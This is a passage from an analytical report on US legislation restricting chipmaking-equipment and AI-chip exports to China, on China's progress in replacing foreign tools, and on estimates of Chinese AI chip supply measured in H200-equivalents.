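Another clause applies to particular buyers, namely every Chinese-owned fab that makes advanced chips and all facilities of five named companies. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* lists the five as CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC. The clause also includes Chinese toolmakers and anyone with a joint venture, research agreement or "other similar type of arrangement" with a covered company, which is much broader than the 50% test in the affiliates rule. These facilities could not get any equipment subject to American jurisdiction, even if it is unlisted. For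 Hua Hong, this would turn a halt that BIS ordered by letter into one that only Congress could fully undo.

The bill's definition of servicing includes training and remote troubleshooting, and American officials would have to deny licences for any of it at covered facilities. The countrywide controls also include servicing, so ASML could not maintain immersion scanners at other Chinese-owned fabs either. This would prevent parts and engineers from reaching SMIC through a neighbouring fab.

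The bill also requires American diplomats to start seeking matching controls from allies at once, and asks them to consider "positive incentives". After 150 days, officials must certify whether each country has adopted equivalent controls. If a country has not, they must also certify that diplomacy is exhausted and that more delay would materially undermine national security, and Commerce must then impose American controls on that country's machines. Officials can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" and the secretaries of defence and energy agree.

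If the ally later adopts equivalent controls, Commerce may withdraw the American ones. If Commerce then finds that the ally has weakened its controls, it must restore the American ones within 60 days of that finding. The bill sets no deadline for making the finding, so an administration could avoid a dispute with the Dutch government by not investigating closely.

The 150-day deadline has a similar weakness. Controls follow only after officials certify that diplomacy has failed and that delay would be harmful, and the bill provides no penalty if they certify nothing. ChinaTalk expects the administration to enforce no more than the minimum.

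A later House text has a stricter trigger but is softer in most other ways. Representative Michael Baumgartner offered it in June 2026 as an amendment to the House defence bill. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) requires Commerce to impose controls unless officials certify that all the allied suppliers have matched them. ChinaTalk found the original House and Senate bills identical in substance, but the June text differs from the Senate bill in ways that greatly affect reversibility.

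| | Senate bill, April 2026 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Sales of listed machines | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing | Licence required, policy of denial | Licence required |
| Companies covered by name | CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC, YMTC | CXMT, SMIC and YMTC, where US controls already restricted them on 1 January 2026 |
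| American controls on allied machines | If officials certify that diplomacy has failed and delay is harmful | Unless officials certify that allies have matched US controls |
| Expiry | None | Five years after enactment |

The amendment doesn't make clear how officials should judge servicing applications. One clause requires them to certify to Congress that they review servicing licences "under the same standard", which might be the presumption of denial that applies to sales. If it isn't, a president could let ASML service SMIC's scanners for years without breaking the law.

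Either timetable gives Chinese fabs time to buy more scanners. If the president signed the act on 20 December 2026, the Senate text would give allies until 19 May 2027, or 17 August with the extension. The House text would give them until 17 August, or 16 October with its extension. At their recent pace of about 90 NXT:1980i scanners a year, Chinese fabs would buy about 37 more in 150 days, 59 in 240 and 74 in 300. They could buy more if they rushed, although the Dutch can refuse licences and ASML's production capacity is limited. Under both texts, officials must explain what they have done to prevent stockpiling before they extend the deadline.

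### The allies' objections

The Dutch government wants to prevent the deadline from taking effect. "Our focus is on making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed," Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen told reporters in Beijing on 25 November, as quoted in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that the Dutch prime minister and trade minister have lobbied against the bill in Washington, and that Germany has also objected.

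Their main argument is about authority. The Dutch foreign ministry says each country is responsible for its own export control policy and calls extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". Bart Groothuis, a Dutch lawmaker, also objects that it is unfair for Washington to want to block European machines while it lets American firms sell AI chips to China. American toolmakers have the opposite complaint, because they lost their servicing business in China in 2022 while ASML and Tokyo Electron kept theirs. The House amendment addresses the toolmakers' complaint by forbidding any extension that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied ones.

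ASML argues that the bill would speed up the development of Chinese machines. The company expects about 20% of this year's sales to come from China, so it has an obvious interest in making that argument, but it could still be right. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank quoted by Freedom Bunker, says European governments see Russia as their main security problem and doubt that Washington shares that view, which makes this a bad time for an American request for help against China.

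The EU could try to resist an American order through its blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with foreign laws that the EU has listed. It added American sanctions on Iran to the list in 2018, but most large European companies left Iran anyway because they valued the American market and dollar banking more. ASML depends on American parts and customers at least as heavily, so it would probably comply with an American order even if the Dutch government told it not to. European resistance has more effect before such an order than after it, because it makes presidents reluctant to issue one.

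### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The proposed AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict the president more than it would restrict any foreign government. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a summary from the bill's Senate sponsor, sets out two levels of control. Under one, the most advanced chips would be off limits to China for 18 months. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, describes these chips as comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

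This year's bill would allow weaker but still advanced chips such as the H200 to be sold to China under licence. Before approving a licence, Commerce would have to certify to Congress that the sale would not reduce American supply, divert chip factories' capacity, break existing rules on users and uses, or give unauthorised parties remote access. Commerce could not issue blanket approvals. Much of this repeats conditions in the BIS rule of January 2026. Banks's office says that rule adopted the main ideas of his earlier GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority in buying AI chips. The Senate passed that bill in 2025, but Nvidia, with White House support, got it removed from the final defence bill. BIS could repeal its rule, whereas this year's bill would make the GAIN AI Act's ideas law.

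An earlier House version went further, requiring Commerce to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences and letting Congress block them by joint resolution, according to Kasanmascheff in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Congress would probably have blocked very little this way, because a joint resolution needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. A president whose administration wants to approve a sale will not sign. Congress has a similar power over arms exports but has never stopped a sale with it. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and Congress did not override him. The notice might still matter, because it would make a large chip sale public before the chips left.

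The companion Chip Security Act, with its compulsory tracking of exported chips, would not change who decides on sales.

### What is in the defence bill

The AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act have a good chance of becoming law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. According to Eastland, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed on 3 December to include all three. A fourth proposal, the BLADE Act, was circulating in November but was not among them. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text, and both chambers still had to vote on it.

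In July, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill was due to include all three bills. But the Senate failed to open debate on 14 July, and eight days later the House passed its own defence bill without a ban on exporting the most powerful chips. Then Jensen Huang's resignation and return as head of Nvidia made chip exports a scandal, and leaders of both parties took up the bills' cause.

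Eastland's sources said the bills had changed little, but one change is important. Under the Senate's original MATCH Act, officials would have to refuse ASML permission to service restricted machines at Chinese fabs. In the version cleared for the defence bill, as in the June House amendment, ASML would need American permission, and officials could grant it. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* says allies would have eight months to comply, which fits the amendment's 240 days and the Senate's 150 days plus 90 equally well. If negotiators started from the House text, they may also have kept its five-year expiry, but neither report confirms this.

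It is also uncertain how long the chip ban would last. Eastland gives "at least 18 months", consistent with Banks's summary from July. Lau and colleagues wrote on 1 December that an updated version would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips and remote access to them. Several drafts were circulating, so both accounts may have been accurate when written.

An 18-month chip ban enacted in December 2026 would lapse in June 2028, while Trump is still president. A five-year MATCH Act enacted at the same time would control chipmaking equipment until December 2031, nearly three years into the next presidential term. The chip control would therefore be the more temporary of the two, unless Congress made the chip ban permanent.

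### From a rule to a statute

The president can currently lift a control within days by having BIS rewrite the rule, without public consultation. If Congress puts the control into a statute, he needs a new act of Congress to lift it. ChinaTalk concludes that the MATCH Act would make American policy on chipmaking machines "almost immutable".

Repeal would be difficult. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome opposition. The July attempt to open debate on the defence bill failed with 50 votes in favour and 46 against, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports. Democrats will hold 56 seats in the new Senate, and many of them want stricter controls. But Congress passes a defence bill every year, so anyone who wanted to soften the act would have a regular opportunity to try.

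A statute would slow the tightening of controls much less than their loosening. The Senate's MATCH Act leaves BIS's existing powers intact, so BIS could add machines or companies the day after enactment. The House text keeps BIS's exemption from public consultation and would have BIS write to the chief executives of foreign toolmakers as soon as controls on their machines took effect. Congress would set minimum controls that any administration could tighten on its own but could weaken only with new legislation.

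Suppose that in 2029 Beijing restricts rare earths again and offers to relent if Chinese fabs can buy immersion scanners. If a BIS rule barred those sales, the president could agree and have BIS suspend it within days, as happened with the affiliates rule. If the Senate's MATCH Act barred them, he could not lift the restrictions in return. That might discourage Beijing from trying, since pressure on the White House would gain it nothing. But if Beijing retaliated anyway, the president would have one fewer concession to offer, and rare earth shortages could last longer. It's hard to say which effect would be stronger.

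The House text would leave him more room, because he could still approve servicing under a presumption of denial. After the five years, any BIS rules issued under the act would presumably remain in force, but BIS could change them like any others.

A president can also decline to enforce a statute. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or see it banned, and the Supreme Court upheld the law. After the deadline passed in January 2025, Trump ordered officials not to enforce the ban and kept extending that order until TikTok completed a deal a year later. Apple and Google still removed the app from their stores for several weeks, until the attorney general assured them in writing that they would not face penalties. ASML and Nvidia would have similar reasons for caution if a president declined to enforce an export law, because a later administration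 could still prosecute them for what they had shipped.

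## Can China replace what it is denied?

Once Chinese firms learn to make a denied product themselves, forbidding its export to China has little effect. The state imposing the controls doesn't choose when firms reach that point, and it can't reverse the substitution afterward. China is much closer to replacing some products than others.

### How Huawei lost TSMC and came back

In May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign fabs made to Huawei's designs with American tools. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and made its last deliveries in September. Huawei had stockpiled several years' worth of American chips, according to Gregory Allen's CSIS study of toolmakers, but its phone business still collapsed. Huawei sold its budget brand, Honor, that November, and its total revenue fell 29% in 2021.

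In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. Fuller attributes the chip to loose American licensing, though many commentators took it as proof that China had overcome the controls. A source close to American toolmakers told Fuller that BIS had been approving machine sales widely, with little regard for its own technical standards. SMIC also had ASML's immersion scanners. So Huawei had replaced TSMC with a Chinese chipmaker, but that chipmaker still depended on foreign machines.

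Huawei also came back with older technology. In 2020 TSMC was making Huawei's best phone processor at 5 nanometres, and three years later SMIC was making one at 7. The Kirin 9030 Pro was the most advanced chip made in China when it came out in late 2025. Kwang and Lee's *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* cites SemiAnalysis's assessment that it performed about as well as the processor in a three-year-old Android flagship.

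### Chip design

Reports of Chinese breakthroughs often mix up three stages of development. A prototype has done the job at least once in a laboratory. A machine on trial is installed in a working fab, where engineers spend months or years measuring its errors, speed and breakdowns. A machine in volume production makes chips that the fab sells. Chip designs go through the same stages, but the designer also needs a fab that can make the chip.

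Several Chinese AI chip designs are in volume production. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell, counts at least nine Chinese companies that have each shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000 AI chips. Alibaba has reportedly delivered over 100,000 of its Zhenwu 810E chips, which it compares with Nvidia's H20. TrendForce expects Chinese designs to take half of China's AI chip market in 2026.

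Chinese companies can design chips that are too advanced for Chinese fabs to make. Electronics360's *Export controls slowed China's chip ambitions. They didn't stop them* (2026) describes a Shanghai start-up, Dishan, that is checking a prototype design for a 2-nanometre AI chip and hopes to sell it by 2028 or 2029. TrendForce thinks Dishan may struggle to find a Chinese fab that can make the chip commercially.

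Huawei is trying to make better chips in the fabs it has. Its approach, which it calls the "τ law", focuses on reducing the time signals take to cross a chip. In a simple wire this time is roughly τ = *R* × *C*, where *R* is the wire's resistance and *C* its capacitance (how much charge it takes to change the voltage). Both grow with length, so halving a wire's length cuts the delay to about a quarter. Huawei says a layout technique called LogicFolding shortens the slowest paths and packs transistors more densely. According to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), a Russian news report, the technique is already in the Kirin 9050 Pro, which Huawei launched on 1 October 2026. The company expects its chips to reach the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, but this is its own target, and matching the density wouldn't by itself match the cost, yield or power use.

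### Etching, deposition and inspection

Chinese etching and deposition machines are in volume production, mainly for older chips. TrendForce told Electronics360 that these and cleaning machines have advanced the most in Chinese fabs. Shivakumar and colleagues put the local share of etching and thin-film deposition sales at 40%. They think these gains probably came mostly from older chips. They also note that Naura reportedly supplies 60% of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces for SMIC's 28-nanometre production.

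Fuller's purchase data show how much the share varied between fabs when the controls of October 2022 began.

| Buyer | Main products | Chinese share of etching purchases | Chinese share of deposition purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| YMTC, 2021 | Advanced flash memory | 21% | 10% |
| Hua Hong, January to October 2022 | Mostly older chips | 38% | 14% |
| GTA, January to October 2022 | Older chips | 87% | 53% |

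GTA is state-controlled, which may explain part of its high share, but the ranking also fits the technical difficulty. At the time, AMEC offered etching machines for 5-nanometre chips only for non-critical steps, where a small error matters less. At 28 nanometres, its machines could also handle some of the more demanding steps. ChinaTalk more recently judged that Chinese machines are at or near the level advanced chips need. If that is right, they have improved a lot since then. SMIC's advanced fab had a strong reason to help improve them after losing its American suppliers in 2022.

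Inspection seems to lag well behind. Fuller found very little progress in 2023, and TrendForce's 2026 list of the most successful Chinese tools doesn't include inspection either. Fuller explains that fab managers are wary of unproven inspection machines because these machines directly affect yield. If one misses a fault, the fab may process thousands more wafers before anyone notices.

### Immersion lithography

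By late 2026 China had moved its immersion DUV scanners from prototypes to trials. Potkin reports in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* that Shanghai Aishengna plans to build about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. She and her source call this mass production, but the source also expected the machine to need further testing and said it was far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan analysts objected that making a handful of scanners is very different from making scanners that work reliably through thousands of wafer runs.

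Two days later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered its first five machines and that fabs were testing them. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei sfida ASML* gives a plan for 12 machines by the end of the year but no source for that number, so the lower figure has better support.

Huawei is coordinating the effort. It invests in suppliers and helps them get their machines into fabs, according to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), which summarises a Financial Times investigation. SMIC and Huawei are testing a machine from Yuliangsheng, whose teams Aishengna has absorbed, according to Potkin. Bernstein analyst Lin Qingyuan told the Financial Times that a prototype achieves nothing alone, because thousands of vendors and customers have to work together to improve it.

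The Yuliangsheng machine reportedly uses projection lenses from the German firm Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. People in the industry think the lenses came from the second-hand market, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. If so, Yuliangsheng can build only as many machines as it can find used lenses for. Huawei has backed a Fujian company that is developing replacement lenses and another company, RSLaser, that is working on the light source. The newspaper also reports that Chinese machines may need several more years of testing and adjustment to match the productivity of ASML's equivalents.

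For AI chips, though, the machines wouldn't have to be as fast as ASML's. Suppose a Chinese scanner handles 100 wafers an hour and runs 40% of the time, and 20% of the dies are usable. If each wafer needs 36 immersion exposures and holds 80 dies, and each AI chip uses two dies, the scanner could print enough dies for about 78,000 AI chips a year. The 25 machines planned for 2026 and 2027 could then support nearly two million chips a year, if the fab had everything else it needed.

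Whether Chinese scanners can replace ASML's for AI chips depends on their accuracy. To make 7-nanometre chips, a scanner must line up repeated exposures to within a few nanometres, whereas low speed only reduces the number of chips it makes. No one has published an independent measurement of the Chinese machines' accuracy. Even a less accurate machine could help by taking over 28-nanometre work, which would free an ASML scanner for AI chips.

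### EUV lithography

China's effort to build an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine is still at the prototype stage. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a prototype that former ASML engineers completed in a Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. It produces EUV light, but as of December 2025 it had made no working chips. The government wants it to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

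ASML's EUV machines fire lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning it into a plasma that gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. That is about a fourteenth of the wavelength used in an immersion scanner. Glass absorbs this light, so the machines focus it with mirrors, which take months to make. Reuters' sources say the Chinese prototype lags mainly because its builders can't get optics like those Zeiss supplies to ASML. The builders have used parts from older ASML machines and from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon.

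A separate company, Langdao Silex, exhibited a light source in autumn 2026, advertising an output of over 15 watts and more than 100 hours of continuous operation. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* points out that the company didn't switch it on at the show and probably measured the power at the plasma, before any losses in the mirrors. Early versions of ASML's NXE:3400 had 125 to 150 watts after those losses, still too little for high-volume production. A wafer needs a certain amount of light, so a scanner with a tenth of the power would print at roughly a tenth of the speed.

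In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that Beijing publicises prototypes partly to persuade Washington that its restrictions are futile. Another points out that publicity also helps state-backed researchers get more funding. But the Shenzhen project was secret, so neither motive can explain it.

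ASML took 18 years to go from its first working EUV prototype in 2001 to machines that made commercial chips in 2019. If China needed half as long from early 2025, its first commercial chips would appear in 2034. China has the advantage of knowing that the method works, and it employs people who have built such machines. It may also be willing to run a machine that no commercial fab would accept. But it lacks ASML's access to Zeiss optics. A few working chips by 2030 seem possible, but a fleet of reliable machines by then seems very unlikely.

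### Market share, money and quotas

Chinese toolmakers' share of sales in their own country has risen a lot, but estimates of the rise disagree.

| Period | Share of chipmaking-tool sales in China | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Under 10% | Bernstein, in Hindustan Times |
| Before the controls tightened | 10–15% | Shivakumar and colleagues |
| 2023 | 9.6%, or 15% by a Bernstein estimate | Allen |
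| 2024 | 25% | Shivakumar and colleagues |
| 2025 | 35% | Shivakumar and colleagues |
| 2026 | Over 25% | Bernstein, in Hindustan Times |

The sources probably count different things. Some may include cheaper equipment, or count machines rather than their value, as an investment bank did in a 2023 report that Fuller criticises. That method gives a furnace the same weight as a scanner. Chinese toolmakers' share can also rise without them selling more. If their sales stay at $10 billion while foreign toolmakers' sales fall from $40 billion to $25 billion because fabs have finished stockpiling, the Chinese share rises from 20% to 29%.

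The state has paid for much of the growth. Shivakumar and colleagues cite an estimate of $150 billion in public funding since 2014 for the whole chip industry, compared with the roughly $53 billion the US CHIPS Act authorised in 2022. The Big Fund, China's main state chip fund, at first spent mostly on fabs and turned to equipment in its second round. Naura alone received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, according to Allen.

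Beijing also has an unpublished rule that at least half the equipment for new fab capacity must be Chinese, according to Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025). A longer version of the story in GDN Online says fabs seeking permission to build or expand must use their procurement tenders to prove they meet the requirement. Infrastructure Brief adds that officials allow exceptions, especially for advanced production lines, where Chinese machines are scarce. Six months later, TrendForce's account in Electronics360 also said officials were tying construction permits to a minimum share of Chinese equipment.

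### Did the controls speed up substitution?

Shivakumar and colleagues think the controls sped up China's replacement of foreign chipmaking tools. Beijing had pressed Chinese companies for decades to buy domestic products, with disappointing results because foreign products were better. The controls gave the companies their own reason to buy Chinese, because they feared losing their foreign suppliers. Chinese toolmakers' market share then rose from 10–15% to 35%. These before-and-after figures have no comparison group, so they can't separate the effect of the controls from that of subsidies and quotas, or from progress that would have happened anyway.

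Another CSIS report, *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, reaches the same conclusion by looking at toolmakers. Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich say the controls "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to remove American machines from their fabs, with orders going to Japanese and European suppliers as well as Chinese ones. Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, both American toolmakers, paid for the report. Both would gain from its recommendation to limit further controls that the United States imposes alone, though that doesn't make the report wrong.

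Lin thinks the controls may force Chinese fabs to work with local makers of lithography tools, whose machines could then improve faster than outsiders expect. It takes thousands of hours in a working fab to find a new scanner's faults, and the fab loses wafers in the meantime. A manager who can buy from ASML has no reason to accept that loss unless that supply may soon be cut off.

Allen puts more weight on what came before the controls. An official roadmap of September 2015 set targets for Chinese fabs to get half their equipment for 90- to 32-nanometre chips from local firms before 2020, and 30% of their equipment for 20- to 14-nanometre chips before 2025. It also called for Chinese immersion DUV machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. The EUV date is close to what people in the Shenzhen project now consider realistic. Beijing set these goals three years before the ban on ZTE,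 so Washington can't have caused them.

His spending data support the same conclusion. In the filings of the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers, he found that research budgets grew very fast both before and after the controls, though growth has slowed somewhat since 2021. The six largest foreign toolmakers also kept increasing their sales in China, so Chinese fabs were still buying foreign machines. He notes that China came to lead in solar panels and electric cars without any American export controls to spur it on.

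The data also leave out much of the work on lithography, because Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment and Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries don't publish comparable figures. Allen himself thinks the growth in foreign sales was mostly stockpiling, which is what fabs would do if the controls had frightened them. A fab can buy three years' worth of ASML machines while helping a local rival to ASML develop its own, as SMIC seems to be doing.

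He also concedes that the controls made Beijing and Chinese companies want local machines more, but says that wanting them isn't enough to build them. From 2022 the controls also cut Chinese toolmakers off from American parts and experts. The effect on each product therefore depends on whether customers or know-how was scarcer. Chinese makers of etching machines seem to have been shorter of customers, since they already made usable machines, and demand from fabs probably helped them a great deal. In EUV development, know-how seems to have been scarcer.

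According to Reuters, the recruitment drive for that know-how began in 2019 and offered chip experts working abroad signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Washington listed Huawei and blocked the sale of ASML's EUV machine the same year. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the controls added urgency to an existing goal.

### What a fair comparison would need

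In the New York Fed paper *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) compared American companies whose Chinese customers had become subject to export controls with unaffected companies. The affected companies became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including customers the controls didn't target, and together lost about $130 billion in market value. This is good evidence that controls break trading relationships beyond the ones they forbid. But the study measured what happened to American suppliers, so it is little help in judging how well Chinese firms replaced them.

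*Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024) used patents to measure how far Chinese and American technology had diverged in each field. Greater divergence was associated with more patents in China, but also with lower productivity and market value at Chinese firms. The data mostly predate the 2022 controls, and patents are a poor guide to whether a machine works in a fab.

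A direct test would compare Chinese toolmakers' share of purchases for controlled and uncontrolled machines:

effect = (change in share for controlled machines) − (change in share for uncontrolled machines)

Comparing controlled machines with uncontrolled ones can understate the effect of controls, because governments control the machines that are hardest to copy. Suppose the Chinese share rises from 5% to 20% for controlled machines and from 15% to 40% for uncontrolled ones. The comparison gives an estimated effect of 15 − 25 = −10 percentage points, which would mean the controls slowed substitution. But if the Chinese share of controlled machines would have risen by only 5 points without controls, the controls added 10.

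Fear of future controls also leads Chinese fabs to replace machines that nobody has restricted yet. YMTC began doing so in 2019. By Fuller's figures, local suppliers' share of deposition purchases by Chinese contract chipmakers rose from 8.5% in 2020 to 25% in the first ten months of 2022, so nearly all of the rise came before the October 2022 controls. Those controls may not have been needed to speed up substitution, or the earlier restrictions on Huawei and SMIC may have already sped it up. The figures can't show which, because they combine controlled and uncontrolled machines.

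A better comparison might be between American and Japanese machines that do the same job in the same Chinese fab. If a fab that could legally buy both cut its American orders by a third and kept its Japanese ones, the reason would probably be fear of American rules rather than technical progress in China. A researcher would then need to know who got the lost orders, since a sale that moves from Lam to Tokyo Electron doesn't make China more self-sufficient. Such data would be hard to get for advanced fabs, which have good reason to hide their suppliers.

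On present evidence, the controls probably sped up the adoption of Chinese machines that already worked, but it is much less clear that they sped up the invention of new ones.

### Would lifting a control bring the buyers back?

Chinese companies return quickly to American AI chips when they can, as their orders for the H20 and the prices they paid for the H200 showed. Much of their software was written for Nvidia's chips, so they can put a new Nvidia server to work within days. They can keep using Ascend servers alongside it, and buying either brand does not commit them to buying it again.

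Beijing is the main obstacle to China depending on American chips again. It limits H200 imports, and Shivakumar and colleagues report that it has encouraged companies to avoid American AI chips "unless absolutely necessary". It has also reportedly told telecoms operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. These measures guarantee Huawei and other Chinese designers customers they might lose in open competition. If the United States lifts a control, China will therefore depend on American chips only as much as Beijing allows. That dependence may shrink each year as programmers adapt more software to Chinese chips.

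Fabs are slower to change their machines in either direction. A fab tunes each production step to a particular model, testing gas flows, temperatures and timings until the yield is good enough. After tuning a step for an etching machine from Naura, switching back to Lam means more tests and more lost wafers, and Washington might restrict Lam again. Toolmakers have told CSIS that their sales in China are growing, but much more slowly than they would if Chinese fabs weren't redesigning their production lines to avoid American machines. Some Chinese customers want no US citizens involved in their orders and ask for shipments from outside the United States, according to Allen.

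The rule on domestic equipment also limits how much a fab can spend on foreign machines. If a new fab spends $8 billion on equipment, at most $4 billion can go to foreign suppliers. Lithography takes about a quarter of equipment spending, so if the fab buys $2 billion of scanners from ASML, it has $2 billion left for all its other foreign machines. Chinese firms would have to supply $4 billion of the remaining $6 billion of equipment. So even if Washington lifted all its controls, Applied Materials, Lam, KLA and their Japanese rivals could together get no more than a third of the fab's spending outside lithography, unless officials made an exception.

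ASML would do much better. Chinese fabs have bought large numbers of its immersion scanners whenever they could, and SMIC still relies on them for volume production while it tests Chinese-made scanners. If the Dutch government allowed EUV sales, SMIC would almost certainly order as many machines as Beijing would pay for.

Allen argues that no change in American policy would persuade China to stop trying to replace foreign machines. He compares the machines to nuclear submarines. If Washington offered to sell China unlimited submarines, he says, China would buy them, copy them and keep building its own. The comparison is convincing about Beijing's goal but less useful for judging how fast China will reach it, because a navy follows government orders, while a commercial fab prefers whichever machine gives the best yield. Chinese fabs kept buying foreign machines for years after 2015, while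 China missed its official targets for local ones.

Renewed ASML sales would probably delay the Chinese scanners but not end the programme. Fabs would have less reason to sacrifice wafers to test them, but Huawei and the state would keep paying for the work. Once a Chinese scanner is good enough for 28-nanometre chips, a fab can use it for those, count it towards the half of its equipment that is meant to be domestic, and buy from ASML only for the finest layers.

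## How many AI chips would China have under each control?

Arguments over export controls often depend on whether China can get "millions of chips". The phrase comes from *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published in January 2025. He predicted that making AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027.

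Amodei was sure that several American companies would have that many chips, but not whether China would. If China got them too, both countries would have such AI, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If it didn't, only the United States and its allies would have such AI for a time, and they might make their lead last by using AI to build better AI. He thought only well-enforced export controls could keep the chips from China.

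Amodei published no calculation behind this forecast, but he seems to have been right about the scale of investment. In September 2026 Epoch AI listed Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. Assuming each Nvidia Blackwell chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is enough for about 470,000 chips, which have the computing power of 1.1 million H200s. Large developers use several sites. Amodei's company, Anthropic, announced in October 2025 that it would use up to a million of Google's AI chips, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Nobody can yet say whether millions of chips are enough for the AI Amodei described, because there is no agreement that anyone has built it.

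Amodei expected several American companies to have millions of chips each. A million chips spread over Chinese telecoms operators, banks and government data centres would not give any one Chinese developer that many. He also guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of AI was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a system that takes two million chips in early 2027 would take about 500,000 a year later. He argues that companies spend such savings on smarter models, so the leaders keep needing more chips. That is plausible, but it means that a shortage of chips only delays China in reaching a given level.

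### Counting in H200s

Chip counts mislead because the chips differ so much. A common unit helps:

H200-equivalents = number of chips × (speed of the chip ÷ speed of an H200)

A million of Huawei's new Ascend 950DTs would match about 505,000 Nvidia H200s in computing speed on 8-bit numbers. The Ascend 950 performs 1,000 trillion of these operations a second, according to OhmyNews' *화웨이·딥시크가 정의하는 '차세대 데이터센터'*, a Korean article on Huawei's designs. Nvidia rates the H200 at 1,979 trillion, so the conversion is 1,000,000 × 1,000 ÷ 1,979.

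Speed can also mean memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads its memory. Training a model or reading a long prompt depends mostly on computing speed, but writing an answer depends more on bandwidth, because the chip rereads the model for each new word or part of a word. The 950DT reads 4 terabytes a second and the H200 reads 4.8, so at writing answers a million 950DTs match about 830,000 H200s.

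| Chip | Computing speed (H200 = 1) | Memory bandwidth (H200 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2.3 | 1.7 |

These ratios come from the makers' own ratings, which probably overstate the performance of Huawei's chips. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview from autumn 2025, McGuire said that the 910C's specifications are close to those of Nvidia's older H100, but that it probably performs quite a bit worse in practice. The estimates below use computing speed because Amodei's claim was about making AI.

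By this measure, no Chinese developer is publicly known to be near a million H200s. OhmyNews reports that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. They would equal about 81,000 H200s, less than a tenth of Colossus 2. Pravda.ru's *DeepSeek считает юани*, a weak source, says that large deliveries of 950DT systems will not start until the end of 2026 or early 2027.

### Huawei's output and the dies from TSMC

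Estimates of Huawei's production differ by a factor of four for 2025 alone, partly because they measure different things.

| Period | Ascend chips | What the number measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | At most 200,000 | US Commerce Department's estimate of what Huawei could make | ChinaTalk |
| 2025 | About 300,000 | Production implied by a Bloomberg report on Huawei's plans for 2026 | ChinaTalk |
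| 2025 | 800,000 | Shipments, as forecast in April 2025 | American Enterprise Institute |
| First half of 2025 | Over 300,000 | Shipments | IDC |
| 2026 | 600,000 | Planned production | ChinaTalk |
| 2026 | 800,000 to 1.6 million | Target of 1.6 million dies, at two dies or one per chip | American Enterprise Institute |
| First half of 2026 | 572,000 | Shipments | IDC |

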